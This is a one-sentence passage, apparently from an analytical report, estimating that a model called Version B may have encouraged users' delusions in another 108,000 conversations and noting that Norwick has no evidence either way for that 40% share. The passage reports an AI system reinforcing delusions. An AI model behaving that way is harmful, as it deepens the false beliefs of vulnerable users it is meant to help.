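If Version B behaved no differently in that 40%, it encouraged delusions in another 108,000 conversations, but Norwick has no evidence either way.
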